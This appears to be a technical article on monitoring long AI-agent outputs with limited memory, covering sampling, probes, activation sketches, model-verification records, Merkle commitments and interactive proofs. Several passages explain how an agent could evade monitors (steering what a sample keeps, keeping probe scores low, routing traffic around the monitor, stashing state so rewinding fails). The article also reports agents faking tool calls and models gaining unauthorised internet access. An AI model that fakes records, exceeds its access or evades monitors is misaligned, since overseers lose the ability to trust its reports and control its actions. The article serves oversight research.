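*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies a source that sees the current sample before it chooses the next item. The paper describes a simple attack in which the source first sends 0.5. If the monitor keeps a number, the source sends a larger one next, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the remaining range each time. Every number that the monitor keeps, even briefly, is then smaller than every number it rejects. Out of a million numbers, a reservoir of 299 keeps about 2,700 at one time or another, so the final sample comes from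 roughly the smallest 2,700 and is useless for estimating the median.

This attack isn't practical, because each halving adds a binary digit and the last numbers would be a million digits long. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that a somewhat larger reservoir is safe when the monitor has a limited list of questions. If it wants to know what share of the stream falls into each of R categories, a reservoir of size

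k ≥ 2 × (ln R + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

gets every share right to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source does. For 1,000 categories, an error of 5 percentage points and 99 percent confidence, k is 9,765. For an error of 1 point it is about 244,000, so the guarantee is more useful for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. Keeping the sample accurate throughout the run, and not just at the end, adds only terms that grow very slowly with the length of the stream.

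If the monitor examines the sample only at the end, an agent that can see the sample can also get a bad command out of the reservoir by producing harmless output until the monitor overwrites the command. Doubling the length of the run halves the command's chance of surviving. The monitor can prevent this by checking each item as soon as it enters the reservoir, which takes about 2,700 checks instead of 299.

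### Checking suspicious parts more often

A monitor can use a probe's scores to choose which tokens to check. In a run with 100 bad tokens in a million, uniform sampling needs 29,956 checks. If the scores make the monitor 100 times as likely to pick a given bad token as a given harmless one, about 1 percent of its picks are bad, and about 300 checks are enough.

The monitor can miss misbehaviour that the probe scores as harmless. If the scores make bad tokens 100 times *less* likely to be picked, the monitor needs about 3 million checks, more than it would take to read every token. If it skips everything below a certain score, it may never find them. An agent that knows how the probe works could deliberately keep its scores low.

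If the monitor picks half of its checks at random, ignoring the scores, it needs at most twice 29,956 checks for 95 percent detection, however bad the scores are. Anthropic's staff did something similar with the summaries of computer use, reading a random sample as well as the cases with high harm ratings. The random checks can also show how much the scores miss, if the misses are common enough to appear among them.

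### How much output companies monitor

These calculations all assume that the monitor can pick any position. If 0.1 percent of an agent's activity never reaches the monitor, and the agent can choose which activity that is, the agent can hide everything harmful there.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what companies disclose about offline monitoring, in which a language model reads the transcripts of internal agents after the agents have acted. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about their offline monitoring. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and how long detection takes.

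It also calls for measuring how many test attacks reach a human reviewer. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a reviewer sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but if employees notice only obvious cases, this is weak evidence that it catches subtle ones.

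Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says this monitoring leaves out less than 0.1 percent of traffic, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic gives sampling rates for particular kinds of internal traffic, not for all of it. In a pilot assessment, METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from its coding tool, Claude Code, and missed all calls to subagents, the helpers an agent starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitor.

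Even with complete coverage, a sample can miss very rare events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. If each incident had appeared in only one transcript, a random 1 percent sample of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the four incidents.

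An operator that keeps the full text can fix a coverage gap later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flagged chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

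Random spot checks work only if the record is accurate. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands and results in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. Sampling more of those transcripts would not have recovered the real commands.

### Compressing activations for later questions

If the operator already knows which linear probe it will use, it can store just the probe's score for each token. At two bytes per score, a million tokens take 2 MB, and scores from a thousand probes take 2 GB. Compressing the activations themselves is worthwhile only when the operator doesn't know what to look for until later, for instance when an incident reveals a behaviour that nobody had trained a probe to detect.

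A *random projection* multiplies each activation x by a fixed random matrix P. In the running example, P could have 512 rows and 8,192 columns, with each entry drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/512. The monitor stores the 512 resulting numbers for each token, so a million tokens at one layer take about 1 GB instead of 16.4 GB. It can regenerate P from a short random seed instead of storing the whole matrix.

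Someone who later has a probe with weights w can compute (Pw) · (Px) as an estimate of w · x. The estimate is correct on average over the possible matrices, with a standard deviation of

√( (|w|²|x|² + (w · x)²) / 512 ),

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors. This is between 4.4 and 6.3 percent of |w||x|.

If w · x is 10 percent of |w||x| for harmful tokens and zero for harmless ones, projection error alone causes a threshold halfway between them to misclassify about 13 percent of tokens. Storing four times as many numbers halves the typical error in the estimate of w · x. If all activations share a large component, subtracting it before projecting also reduces the error, because the error grows with the length of the vector being projected.

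The calculation assumes that the activations don't depend on P. An activation can change in 7,680 of its 8,192 dimensions without affecting the stored numbers, so an adaptive source that knew P could, in principle, hide changes there.

Other sketches use the fact that activations often vary mainly in a few directions. Antil and Verma (2025), in *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring*, build on a method that summarises a large table of numbers in three random sketches and updates them as each column arrives. They cite a bound on the expected error of its reconstruction,

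error ≤ √6 × τ,

where τ is the error of the best possible approximation with r directions, and both errors are square roots of summed squares over the whole table. With r at 50, the reconstruction of a million tokens at one layer would take about 204 MB. But the bound covers only the total error. Fifty harmful tokens contribute little to that total, so the sketch could lose exactly what a monitor needs.

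Antil and Verma keep the record's size fixed by using exponential moving averages, which give older activations less weight. Their method cut the memory needed to track training by 93 to 99 percent, but they tested it on small image classifiers and networks for physics equations, not on language models.

An operator who still has the tokens and weights could replay the run, so the 1 GB projection mainly saves them that computation. It also keeps traces of any changes someone made to the activations during the run.

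### Records that show which model ran

A much smaller record is enough to check whether the activations came from the model a provider claims to run. A provider could save money by using a smaller model or less precise numbers, or it could add a hidden system prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks for such changes by recording the largest values in the model's last layer.

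Every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values in an activation. It computes a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes. With 2 extra bytes for decoding, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 MB per million tokens.

The checker replays the recorded tokens on the claimed model, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. Replay produces rounding differences, which affect large values less, but the checker still allows for some noise. A computer stores each value as a power of two and a string of digits. The checker rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ or if the digits differ too much.

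In the tests, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while hidden system prompts produced at least 67 and different models at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no misses and no false alarms, but the margin was small for models running with one-byte numbers. Rounding errors also grew with length. The growth was only moderate across 2,048 tokens, but a million tokens is nearly 500 times longer.

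*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method to train a model on computers that the developers didn't control. The checker could verify text up to 100 times faster than the provider generated it, and could save more time by checking only random batches. Providers couldn't predict which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest on all of them. If cheating on a batch saves a provider $1 and getting caught costs $100, checking slightly more than 1 percent of batches makes cheating unprofitable, though this deters only providers that care about the penalty.

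*DiFR* presents two alternatives. One, Token-DiFR, stores only the tokens and the random seed used to pick them. The checker replays the tokens with the same random numbers and finds which token it would have picked at each position. Honest runs matched on over 98 percent of tokens. Where the choices differ, the score measures how far the recorded token fell short of the checker's choice. Averaged over 300 tokens, the score separated models with four-bit weights from the originals with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting a cache with one-byte numbers usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

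Activation-DiFR stores a random projection of the activation, as above, but with only 2 to 32 numbers. The checker recomputes the activation, projects it with the same matrix, and measures the distance between the two projections. Activation-DiFR needed two tokens to detect four-bit weights. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect the one-byte cache with an AUROC of 0.999 at false alarm rates below 1 percent.

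| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of chip | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

The values can be below one byte because the provider records only some of the tokens. The last row shows how much numerical noise matters. The researchers set their thresholds using honest runs on several types of chip and software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest software package differed from the others about as much as the one-byte cache did, so they excluded that package from the main results. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, because that can't be determined statistically.

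A matching activation record shows that the claimed model would compute these activations for this text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate the text with a smaller model, then run the claimed model over it and record its activations. Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because the text also has to match what the claimed model would sample with the same random seed.

None of these methods shows whether the model behaved safely. If an agent's weights lead it to delete a user's files, the run still passes every check. The checks can support other monitors, such as a probe that reads replayed activations. The probe's readings apply to the real run only if the replayed model is the one that ran.

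### Fixing a record before the check

A provider that learns which positions the checker will examine might alter the record there. To avoid being suspected of this, the provider can publish a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to the whole record, before the checker chooses the positions. The usual method is a *Merkle tree*, which uses a cryptographic hash function. This function turns any data into a short string (here 32 bytes), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string.

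The provider hashes each entry in the record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. A million entries take 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. To open one entry, the provider sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, for a total of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published root. Openings for 299 random checks take about 191 kB, not counting the entries themselves.

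A one-pass monitor can also build the tree itself, keeping at most one unfinished hash per level, or 640 bytes for a million entries. It can then leave the record with an untrusted storage provider and verify any entry it later looks up. This lets the monitor recall any one of n facts without storing n bits, as long as the provider answers and can't break the hash function. But the tree can only show that an entry hasn't changed since the monitor hashed it, so it won't reveal a tool call that an agent faked before then.

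Numerical noise means the checker's recomputed activations can differ slightly from the provider's, and a change in a single bit produces a completely different hash. The checker therefore can't rely on comparing hashes. The provider has to reveal the actual values it hashed, and the checker compares them with its own, within some tolerance.

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) uses a Merkle tree to close a gap in SVIP, an earlier method in which the checker asks for a compressed activation after the provider has answered. Under SVIP, a dishonest provider can use the claimed model for the checker's requests and a cheaper one for its users. In Liu's method, the provider extracts the 32 strongest readable features at each position of the output, builds the tree over them and sends the root with its answer. The checker then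 opens random positions and compares their features with reference values for 96 published test prompts.

In Liu's tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, this method rejected all 17 substitutes and none of 112 honest runs. With so few honest runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 percent. The commitment added 224 bytes per request and increased running time by at most 2.1 percent when the server handled 32 requests at once. A provider can get around the check by running the claimed model just to build the tree, but this took 97 percent as long as honest service, so it would save little time.

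Other recent systems commit to different parts of the computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which requires caching about 1 kB per token. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary user's and reveals itself only after getting the answer. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the provider commits to all activations in a form it can open at selected points. The paper compared several kinds of tree and found that a Merkle tree was the fastest to build.

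*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole run in 163 chunks and proves cryptographically that five of them are correct. In one test, the proof was 4.34 MiB, and a checker without the model's weights verified it in 46 seconds. Producing the run and the proof took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. Five random chunks would include at least one wrong chunk about 41 percent of the time if 16 of the 163 were wrong, and about 3 percent of the time if only one were wrong.

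## Proofs that let a small verifier check a long computation

A monitor with little memory (the verifier) can get help from a party that kept everything (the prover), such as the server that stores an agent's log, without having to trust it. As the output streams past, the verifier uses secret random choices to compute a few numbers from it. The prover later sends an answer with evidence, which the verifier checks against those numbers. The experiments described here used synthetic data, a hash function and a small image classifier, not the outputs of language models.

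### Looking up one of a million items

The INDEX bound implies that a monitor without help needs several megabytes to recall any one of a million unpredictable numbers of about 8 bytes each. In 2009, Chakrabarti, Cormode and McGregor introduced *annotated data streams*, in which a prover that has seen the same stream sends the verifier a single message. With an 8 kB message, the monitor needs only 8 kB of memory.

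The method arranges the items in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a *field* under this arithmetic, and with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 each element fits in 8 bytes. For each row, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 has the row's entries as its values at 0, 1, …, 999.

1. Before the stream starts, the verifier picks a secret random point r in the field.
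2. For each row, it keeps one number, the value of that row's polynomial at r. When an item a arrives in column j, the verifier adds a × w_j to the row's number. The weight w_j is the value at r of the polynomial that is 1 at j and 0 at every other column.
3. After the stream, the verifier asks for an item, say the one in row 417 and column 86. The prover sends the polynomial for row 417 in the form of its 1,000 values, which are just the row's entries.
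4. The verifier computes the value of this polynomial at r. If it equals the number kept for row 417, the verifier accepts the entry in column 86.

For example, if p = 11 and a row has two entries, 3 and 5, the polynomial is the line 3 + 2X. If the secret point is 6, the line's value there is 15, so the verifier keeps 4, the remainder after dividing by 11. A prover that claims the row is 3 and 7 sends the line 3 + 4X. Its value at 6 is 27, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the verifier rejects it. The two lines meet only at X = 0, so the false claim would have passed only if the secret point had been 0.

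For the full table, the polynomials have degree at most 999, so two different ones agree at no more than 999 points. The soundness error is therefore at most 999/p, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, however much computing power the prover has. *Streaming Graph Computations with a Helpful Advisor* (2010) points out that the verifier can read the proof as another stream, so it doesn't need to store the message either.

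With a table of v rows and h columns, the verifier needs memory for v numbers and a message of h numbers. The table must hold all n items, so v × h must be at least n.

| Rows | Columns | Verifier's memory | Proof length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 800 kB | 80 bytes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 kB | 8 kB |
| 10 | 100,000 | 80 bytes | 800 kB |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 8 bytes | 8 MB |

No other method that uses a single message can do much better. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) cites a proof that the product of such a method's memory and message length must be at least on the order of n.

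If only a few of the possible items occur, the memory and proof length needed can depend on the number that occur rather than the number possible. For example, an agent may contact only 10,000 of 2¹²⁸ possible web addresses. In *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2013), the prover describes a mapping from the huge set of possible items to a much smaller set, and the verifier uses a table for the smaller set. The product of memory and proof length then only has to reach the number of items that occur, apart from logarithmic factors.

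The verifier never reveals r, so it can use the same 8 kB for many lookups. According to *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (2014), the verifier's chance of being fooled even once grows only in proportion to the number of lookups. For a million lookups, that chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A prover that already has the finished record can also give a hint before the verifier starts reading. In an example from *Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015), the hint is the median, and the verifier only has to count the items above it and the items below it. A hint would also work for the split password, because a prover could give the positions of the two fragments in 40 bits. Showing that no such pair exists is much harder, because the evidence has to cover the whole record.

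### What a conversation adds

Cormode, Thaler and Yi let the verifier reply to the prover, which reduces both memory and communication from 1,000 numbers to a few dozen. They call such a protocol a *streaming interactive proof*. For a million items, the verifier picks 20 secret random numbers, r₁ to r₂₀, one for each level of a binary tree over the items. Each node at level j has the value

left child + r_j × right child.

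The verifier keeps only the root's value and the 20 random numbers, 168 bytes in all. It can add each item's contribution to the root as the item arrives, so it doesn't need to build the tree.

Suppose there are four items, 2, 3, 8 and 1, with r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 2. The nodes above them are 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 and 8 + 5 × 1 = 13, and the root is 17 + 2 × 13 = 43. The verifier asks for the third item.

1. The prover answers 8 and also sends its neighbour, 1.
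2. The verifier computes 8 + 5 × 1 = 13. Only then does it reveal r₁.
3. The prover uses r₁ to compute the neighbouring node, 17, and sends it.
4. The verifier computes 17 + 2 × 13 = 43, which matches the root.

If the prover had answered 9, the verifier would have computed 14 in step 2. The prover would then have needed to send 15 to reach 43, but it knows neither r₂ nor the root. For a million items, the soundness error is at most 20/p, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the two parties exchange about 330 bytes. Thaler reports later protocols for this problem that need only a constant number of rounds.

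The verifier can't reuse its secret numbers after the conversation, because a prover that knows them could make up values that lead to the right root. It therefore needs a fresh set for each later question, and it must have maintained that set from the start of the stream. Beyond about 48 separate lookups, these sets take more memory than the 8 kB table. The verifier can, however, use one set to ask several questions at once, round by round.

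### Checking a statement about the whole stream

A Merkle tree also lets a small verifier check single entries, and it allows any number of lookups as long as nobody can break the hash function. Streaming interactive proofs can also check totals over the whole stream. Their main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund and co-authors developed for interactive proofs.

Suppose a log can contain four files, which occur 2, 3, 0 and 1 times. The prover claims that the squared counts sum to 14. The two parties label the files (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and use the polynomial f(x, y) = 2 − 2x + y, whose values at these points are the four counts. The verifier has picked a secret point, (3, 5), and computed f(3, 5) = 1 during the stream by adding a file's fixed weight each time that file occurred.

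1. The prover sends g(X) = f(X, 0)² + f(X, 1)² = 13 − 20X + 8X². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 13 + 1 = 14.
2. The verifier computes g(3) = 25 and reveals the 3.
3. The prover sends h(Y) = f(3, Y)² = 16 − 8Y + Y². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 16 + 9 = 25.
4. The verifier checks that h(5) = 1 equals the square of the value it kept.

A prover that claims 15 must send a false g in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so in a large field the false g almost certainly has the wrong value at the secret point 3. The prover must then send a false h to match that value, and the final check compares h with a number that only the verifier knows. The soundness error is at most the number of variables times the highest degree in any variable, divided by p. A million possible files require 20 variables, so the bound is 20 × 2/p, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

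The sum of squared counts equals the number of items exactly when no item has occurred twice. A one-pass monitor with little memory can't in general tell whether an agent has repeated an action, but it can with a prover's help. A small change to the protocol also handles set disjointness, which here means that no forbidden file was changed. The prover shows that the sum, over all files, of a file's count in the forbidden list times its count in the changed list is zero. For a million files, the verifier needs about 200 bytes instead of 125 kB.

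Cormode and colleagues implemented the protocol for squared counts and compared it with a one-message version. The interactive verifier's memory and the proof each stayed below 1 kB, even for gigabytes of data. Both prover and verifier handled about 20 million updates per second on one processor core. With about four million possible items, the interactive prover took 0.2 seconds, while the one-message prover took minutes. The verifier caught every altered proof the researchers tried.

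A protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extends the idea to any computation that splits into a modest number of layers, each computable in parallel. The prover claims a final result, and each stage replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer before it. The last claim is about the input at a random point, and the verifier checks it against its own value. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) notes that, for a large class of regularly structured computations, the verifier's memory and time then grow only with powers of log n. In principle, the protocol could check a recomputation of a transformer's activations from recorded tokens, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The verifier would also have to make a pass over the weights, and the prover would have to use exact whole-number arithmetic, which was slow in the *Seal,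 Then Sample* test.

### How an encoding spreads an error

In a streaming proof, the verifier reads the whole input. Other proof systems let it read only a few random positions of a long proof. Random spot checks of an ordinary record rarely find one bad item in a million, but these systems work because the prover first encodes the record so that a single change affects most of the encoded values.

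For example, to encode a million items, the prover finds the polynomial T of degree below a million whose values at 1, 2, …, 1,000,000 are the items, then writes out T's values at eight million points. Two different polynomials of degree below a million agree at fewer than a million points, so changing a single item changes more than seven-eighths of the encoded values.

The verifier doesn't have a correct copy to compare these values with, so it checks whether they follow the rules of the computation. Suppose each item should be the square of the one before it. Then T(x + 1) − T(x)² is zero for every x from 1 to 999,999, which makes it a multiple of

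Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 999,999).

The prover also encodes the quotient, Q, and the verifier checks at random points that

T(x + 1) − T(x)² = Z(x) × Q(x).

If any step is wrong, the left side isn't a multiple of Z, so no polynomial Q can make the two sides identical. Both sides have degree below two million, so they agree at fewer than two million of the eight million points, and each random check catches the error with probability above three-quarters. The probability that twenty random checks all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

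This calculation assumes that T and Q are polynomials of limited degree, which the verifier can test approximately with more random queries. It also assumes that the prover fixed both encodings before it saw the queries. Otherwise the prover could invent three values that satisfy the equation at each point the verifier asks about. To prevent this, the prover usually commits to both encodings with a Merkle tree.

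### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the commitment with rewinding, which requires the verifier to control the prover's machine. An operator running an AI model can rewind it by saving its state and restoring it later. The prover computes the encoded proof but doesn't send it, and the verifier saves the prover's state at that point. The verifier then asks for one position of the proof at a time, restoring the saved state before each new question. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and a single question, so the answers are as fixed as if the prover had written them all down in advance.

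The method is also meant to check computations that call on something nobody can write as arithmetic, such as a human judgement or a query to an outside database. Complexity theorists call such a source an *oracle*. The verifier can call the oracle too, but each call may take a lot of time or money. No efficient proof system works for every such computation, because a single oracle answer might decide the result, and the verifier would have to repeat every call to be sure that the prover hadn't changed an answer.

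Guan and colleagues therefore consider only *ε-robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The protocol has three parts.

1. The prover runs the computation, records every intermediate value and every oracle answer, and encodes this record.
2. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. This part involves no oracle calls.
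3. The verifier picks (ln 6)/ε oracle calls at random, rounded up, recovers each question and recorded answer from the encoding, and puts the same questions to the oracle itself.

If the claimed result is false but follows from the recorded answers, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. The random calls in step 3 then miss every wrong answer with probability at most 1/6. For ε = 0.01, this takes 180 calls, however large the computation is. The other parts of the protocol add at most another 1/6 to the probability of error.

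The table gives the costs for a soundness error of 1/3. The computation has n input bits, m output bits and S basic operations, and N = n + m + S. "Roughly" means up to powers of log N.

| Cost | Bound |
|---|---|
| Verifier's preparation, once per computation | roughly N |
| Verifier's time for each input | roughly n + m + 1/ε |
| Verifier's oracle calls | of the order of 1/ε |
| Prover's time | of the order of N, plus roughly 1/ε |
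| Rounds of conversation | of the order of log N |
| Communication | roughly 1/ε |

Twenty-six repetitions reduce the error below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The bounds hold against a prover with unlimited computing power and don't rely on cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because recent AI-generated results, still under review, would undermine some cryptographic assumptions if correct.

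### The digit experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier they trained to guess the digit from only six of an image's bright pixels. It guessed correctly for 59.4 percent of random selections. For each image, the computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit.

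The researchers ran the protocol on 50 images, increasing the number of oracle calls in the computation from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. A single run had a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The table shows the medians for some of the sizes.

| Oracle calls in the computation | Verifier's oracle calls | Time to run it directly | Verifier's time, relative to that | Prover's time, relative to that |
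|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier made about 76 oracle calls at every size and became faster than direct computation when the direct computation needed about seven million calls. The timings understate the possible saving, because the researchers had computed all the classifier's answers in advance, so each call was only a table lookup. If each call ran a large model, the verifier would save time on far smaller computations.

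But Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many votes itself. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test did neither. The researchers also selected images whose smallest computation had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is.

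A second experiment replaced the commitments in Flock, a proof system for checking many evaluations of a hash function, with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a weaker security setting, which is enough because a prover under the verifier's control gets only one attempt per run. A prover that can retry in private needs a much stricter setting.

### What rewinding requires

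The theorem bounds the verifier's time and its number of oracle calls, but not its working memory. In the preparation step, the verifier reads the full description of the computation and stores a representation of it, which can be about as large as the computation. The verifier can reuse this representation for every input, but needs random access to it. The digit experiment avoided the preparation step only because the majority vote consists of identical blocks. Replaying a million tokens in the running example takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, so a verifier could never store that computation step by step and would have to use its repetitive structure.

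Rewinding also fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. For example, an agent could record the questions so far in an outside file or in a message to another agent. The operator has to restore everything the agent can read, including its source of random numbers, or block its access to whatever isn't restored. An outside auditor can't use the method on a company's servers unless the company gives the auditor that control.

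The theorem treats saving and restoring the prover's state as taking no work. A transformer on its own needs almost none, because the operator only has to drop the newest entries from the KV cache. A prover that also runs programs needs a snapshot of the whole machine, which the verifier restores before every question.

### Debate between two provers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a person or a weaker model to supervise stronger models. Two models defend different answers, and a judge decides between them. Debate requires neither robustness nor rewinding, but it assumes that one of the two models is truthful.

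Suppose two provers disagree about the result of a program with a million steps. The verifier asks both for the program's state halfway through. If they agree on it, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the verifier can check itself. The method doesn't require any encoding. But it fails if both provers give the same false result, which could happen if they are copies of one model.

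A truthful prover can lose a debate to a dishonest one that uses an *obfuscated argument*, which divides a false claim into so many plausible parts that the truthful prover can't find the wrong one. *Prover-estimator debate*, a newer version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses this problem but assumes a form of stability, which is similar to robustness. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, if a model misinterprets the task at the start, that mistake can ruin everything that follows.

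Earlier in 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi gave protocols for robust computations that drop the assumption of a truthful prover without using rewinding, but nobody has implemented them. According to Guan and colleagues, the verifier's work in these protocols depends on the size or depth of the computation, and the most efficient version relies on cryptography.

### Stating safety as a claim

All these systems prove that a certain computation on a certain record gives a certain result. "This output is safe" isn't a claim of that form until someone specifies the record, the rule that decides what counts as safe, and the judge that the rule uses.

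Suppose an operator divides a million-token output into 1,000 pieces and has a judge label each one as harmful or harmless. The output passes if the judge labels fewer than 100 pieces harmful. If the judge would label 20 pieces harmful, changing any 79 answers doesn't alter the result, so the computation is robust with ε = 0.079. But a safety rule would more likely require that *no* piece is harmful. A single changed answer then reverses a "pass", and the verifier has to consult the judge about all 1,000 pieces. The robust protocols are therefore least useful for detecting rare harm, as are random spot checks.

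The operator can avoid this problem if the judge is a language model with fixed weights. The judge's calculations then become part of the computation, and the encoding would expose even one false label. The prover has to prove every step of the judge's work, which takes a lot of computation, and the proof shows only that this judge found nothing. If the judge misses a password split between two pieces, the proof will still be valid even though the output is harmful. The record itself also has to be accurate, as with a Merkle tree.

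A robust computation tolerates a human judge's scattered mistakes, as long as they affect no more than a fraction ε of the answers. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because a person who misunderstands one kind of attack may mislabel every example of it. AISI lists systematic mistakes as an open problem for debate, along with how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent or repeat the same error.

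AISI also asks whether a proof could show that a model is honest when it can't show that the model is correct. Some questions have no answer that anyone can verify, and the existing theorems on prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing about the result in those cases. AISI tentatively defines a model as honest if no small computation can distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A model that knowingly gave wrong answers would fail this test if a simple check could reveal what it knew.
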